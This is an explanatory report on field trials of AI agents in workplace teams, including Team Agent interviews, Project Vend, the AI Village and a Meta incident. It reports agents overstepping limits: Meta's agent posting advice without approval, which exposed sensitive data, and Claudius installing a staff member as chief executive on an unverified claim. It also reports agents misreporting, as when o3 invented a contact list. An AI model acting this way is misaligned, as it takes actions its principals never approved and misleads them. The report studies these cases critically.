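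An engineering lead once told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking. The agent sent the lead a direct message saying it would appreciate getting such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. The message is weak evidence of feelings, because the agent's instructions encouraged it to behave like a teammate.

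Others found the agent's private comments alarming. It criticized the tone of a joke because it had missed the sarcasm, and one person began to feel they had to be positive all the time. Several participants felt watched, and one suspected that their team was using the chat less. The agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, but unlike those systems, it also commented on people's messages.

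People also disagreed about who was in charge. One person compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. The team's rules for settling conflicting instructions would help, but Team Agent's users also disagreed about whether it should challenge people. Some disliked reminders from an agent, while others wanted it to object to bad ideas as a good program manager would. One manager thought the agent could usefully criticize a manager's behavior when nobody else dared to.

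### Initiative before trust

People were more patient with Team Agent's mistakes if they felt they had chosen to experiment with it. One participant felt management had forced it on the team, and resented how much it spoke without being asked. Another complained that the team had never agreed to private messages, even though the system had an approved list. The researchers think the way an administrator sets up and explains the list may matter as much as the setting itself. People who signed a form at the start may not remember months later what they agreed to.

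Participants often compared the agent to a junior employee, who would start with easy tasks and get more freedom after doing them well. Team Agent had a lot of freedom from the start. One person soon learned not to trust it and began to ignore it, while another felt they had to watch everything it did.

At least two teams set their own limits on the AI teammate. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-risk tasks within the team's chat, where colleagues could correct mistakes. The other kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". The AI could be excellent at finding faults in code but terrible at social norms, a combination that participants didn't expect from a person. Its record with code was therefore a poor basis for deciding whether it should interrupt a meeting.

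People also couldn't see how the AI teammate learned from them. One participant asked it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant didn't know where it had stored the instruction. The flood-response team could keep a page of standing instructions for each agent, with the name of the person who gave each one. An engineer who told the forecasting agent to post less could then check that it would still send urgent warnings.

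### How much can 17 interviews tell us?

The cases can reveal weak points in a design. For example, one complaint about private messages shows that an approved list doesn't always make people feel they have a choice. But the interviews can't show how common such problems are. People could have told the same stories whether 100 of the agent's 11,000 responses caused trouble (under 1%) or 3,000 did (about 27%).

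The researchers deliberately recruited people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the sharply divided opinions partly reflect whom they chose. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. They all worked for one company that was unusually enthusiastic about new technology. The developers were still changing the agent during the five months, so someone who gave up on it early may have described problems that later users never had.

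Some of Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper. To reduce this conflict of interest, researchers who joined after the agent's release chose the participants and conducted and analyzed the interviews. The developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotes, and they reviewed the finished paper. Everyone still had the same employer, but the paper reports plenty that is unflattering to the product.

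The interviews rely on participants' memories, and the researchers did not measure changes in how people worked. They suggest using the chat logs in future studies to measure, for example, how often colleagues stopped answering a question after the agent replied.

### What the researchers propose

The proposals respond to problems that people reported, but the study doesn't compare teams with and without them.

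| Proposal | What teams already had or tried | What remains a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions made for agents | Access to files on the same terms as a person | Separate permissions, clear marks on agents' actions and an easy way to undo them |
| A code of conduct | Optional instructions for each team's copy | Agreed limits on behavior, decisions reserved for people and spaces without agents |
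| A stated place in the hierarchy | Informal comparisons with interns and new hires | A formal position and a clear chain of responsibility |
| Gradual release of initiative | Low-risk tasks first, in at least two teams | A system that widens an agent's freedom as it proves reliable |
| Consent | Signed agreements and approved lists for private messages | Adoption decided by each team, not imposed from above |

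An easy way to undo an agent's work seems the most urgent of these, because the others will sometimes fail. When Team Agent made a series of mistaken edits, people had no simple way to find and reverse only its changes. The flood-response team needs a way to do this before it lets the planner edit a shared bus schedule. If a bus has already left, its driver would also need a corrected order.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on workplace interviews to distinguish several roles an AI agent can have in the hierarchy. An assistant leaves decisions to workers, an arbiter makes decisions that workers have to explain to others, and a manager directs workers. One agent can have more than one of these roles. For example, the planner assists an engineer who asks for a travel time, but it manages a driver when it assigns her a route.

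A code of conduct may need rules for people too. Microsoft researchers interviewed 22 employees and collected 1,534 survey answers for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026). They identified what they call "AI work etiquette", the obligations people have when they prepare and share work done with AI.

### Trials with several agents

Other field reports include more agents, although the people who ran the projects usually wrote the reports. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small shops that the company and Andon Labs operated in Anthropic's offices. An agent called Claudius managed the shops, another called Clothius designed merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. Employees bought things and often tried to trick the agents into bad deals.

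After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, and the agents gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

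The business did better than in an earlier trial. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It also thinks that separate roles helped, with Clothius handling merchandise and Claudius selling food and drinks. Both explanations are plausible, but the company also changed the models, tools and instructions, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

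During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company supported the same name. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive. People had to put Cash back in charge. The planner should likewise ask who counted the residents before accepting a message that "all residents prefer the hill road".

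False information can also spread among agents. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a project in which AI models from several companies pursued open-ended goals and shared a group chat. With people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. While planning the event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted that it existed, and they spent more than eight hours searching for it.

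Newer models did much better on similar goals. Tekofsky calls the project's events "existence proofs" because they show that something can happen, but not how often. In a few further trials, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group, so the extra agents may not have helped in proportion to their number.

The trial with the most people and agents took place in June 2026 at a month-long gathering in California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents each served one participant, recommending events and negotiating introductions with the other agents. The system showed people 572 possible introductions, and in 147 cases (26%) both sides began to chat. But one man's schedule overflowed, though each suggestion might have been sensible on its own. Four or five people asked to meet him after a single talk.

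Participants also created AI personas to represent them in allocating $10,000 of community money. The system recorded the final allocation without participants confirming it. One participant said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another disagreed with one of their own persona's votes. Cosmos Institute, which helped run the trial, concludes that people need to approve decisions that agents make in their name. The participants depended on one another much less than teammates do, but the flood-response team would face the same issue if an agent spoke for forty households.

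An agent's advice can also cause harm through a person who follows it. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question on an employee forum, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the advice, which gave employees without authorization access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said nobody had mishandled user data. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have prevented the incident, but only if the engineer had checked the advice properly.

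In software projects, programmers submit proposed changes, called pull requests, for others to review, so acceptances can be counted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research that found projects accepted pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human ones from the same programmers and projects. In another sample of rejected changes from agents, common causes included duplication, failed tests and abandonment by reviewers. Some rejections may therefore reflect a shortage of reviewers' time as well as bad code.

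### Advice from a company that sells agents

Anthropic sells Claude Tag, an agent that everyone in a workplace chat channel can share, so its advice on mixed teams is also marketing. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says an internal version creates 65% of the company's product team's code, which is a measure of use, not code quality. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends open information, defined roles, a written long-term goal set by people, and more autonomy for agents that prove reliable. Anthropic also teaches this advice in a 45-minute course.

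Some of this matches what Team Agent's users wanted. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's product chief, Jaime DeLanghe, says that people should feel an agent's value rather than have it mandated. Slack sells the software Claude Tag works in, so she isn't a neutral judge either. She admits that linking the use of such tools to business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

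Anthropic's advice on openness applies less well here. Anthropic recommends making most channels and documents available within a few clear security boundaries, because agents can use only what they can read. But Team Agent already had access to the old notes and the draft poster, and giving it more files without marking which were current or ready to share could have made both problems worse.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes permissions much like those the Google researchers propose. The agent uses its own accounts, and administrators decide what it can access in each channel. A member can therefore ask it to read code that they couldn't open themselves. In the flood-response team's shared channel, a residents' representative could get hospital records the same way if the planner had access to them there. Administrators can prevent this by limiting the agent to what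 the least privileged member may see. The article doesn't report how well these controls prevent leaks.

In the guide's most detailed example, a team of several people and several agents worked on a large backlog of software tasks. One group of agents checked whether anyone was already working on each task and estimated its difficulty. Another group wrote code for the easy and medium tasks. People reviewed every decision at first, then taught the agents which difficult choices to refer to a person. The agents wrote weekly reports of their mistakes, and over time the team's leader gave them harder work. Anthropic reports no comparison with a team that worked differently.

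Anthropic's *Practical ways to get started* suggests that beginners start with three to five people, one agent and one visible job, such as a morning briefing. It recommends giving the agent more freedom on a task once it has done that task well "several times in a row". That could be too soon, because an agent that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five in a row right. The flood-response team's twenty practice cases are a safer test.

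The team that cleared the backlog also taught its agents to save up questions so that people could answer several at once. The planner could save up questions about tomorrow's shelters, but not urgent ones.
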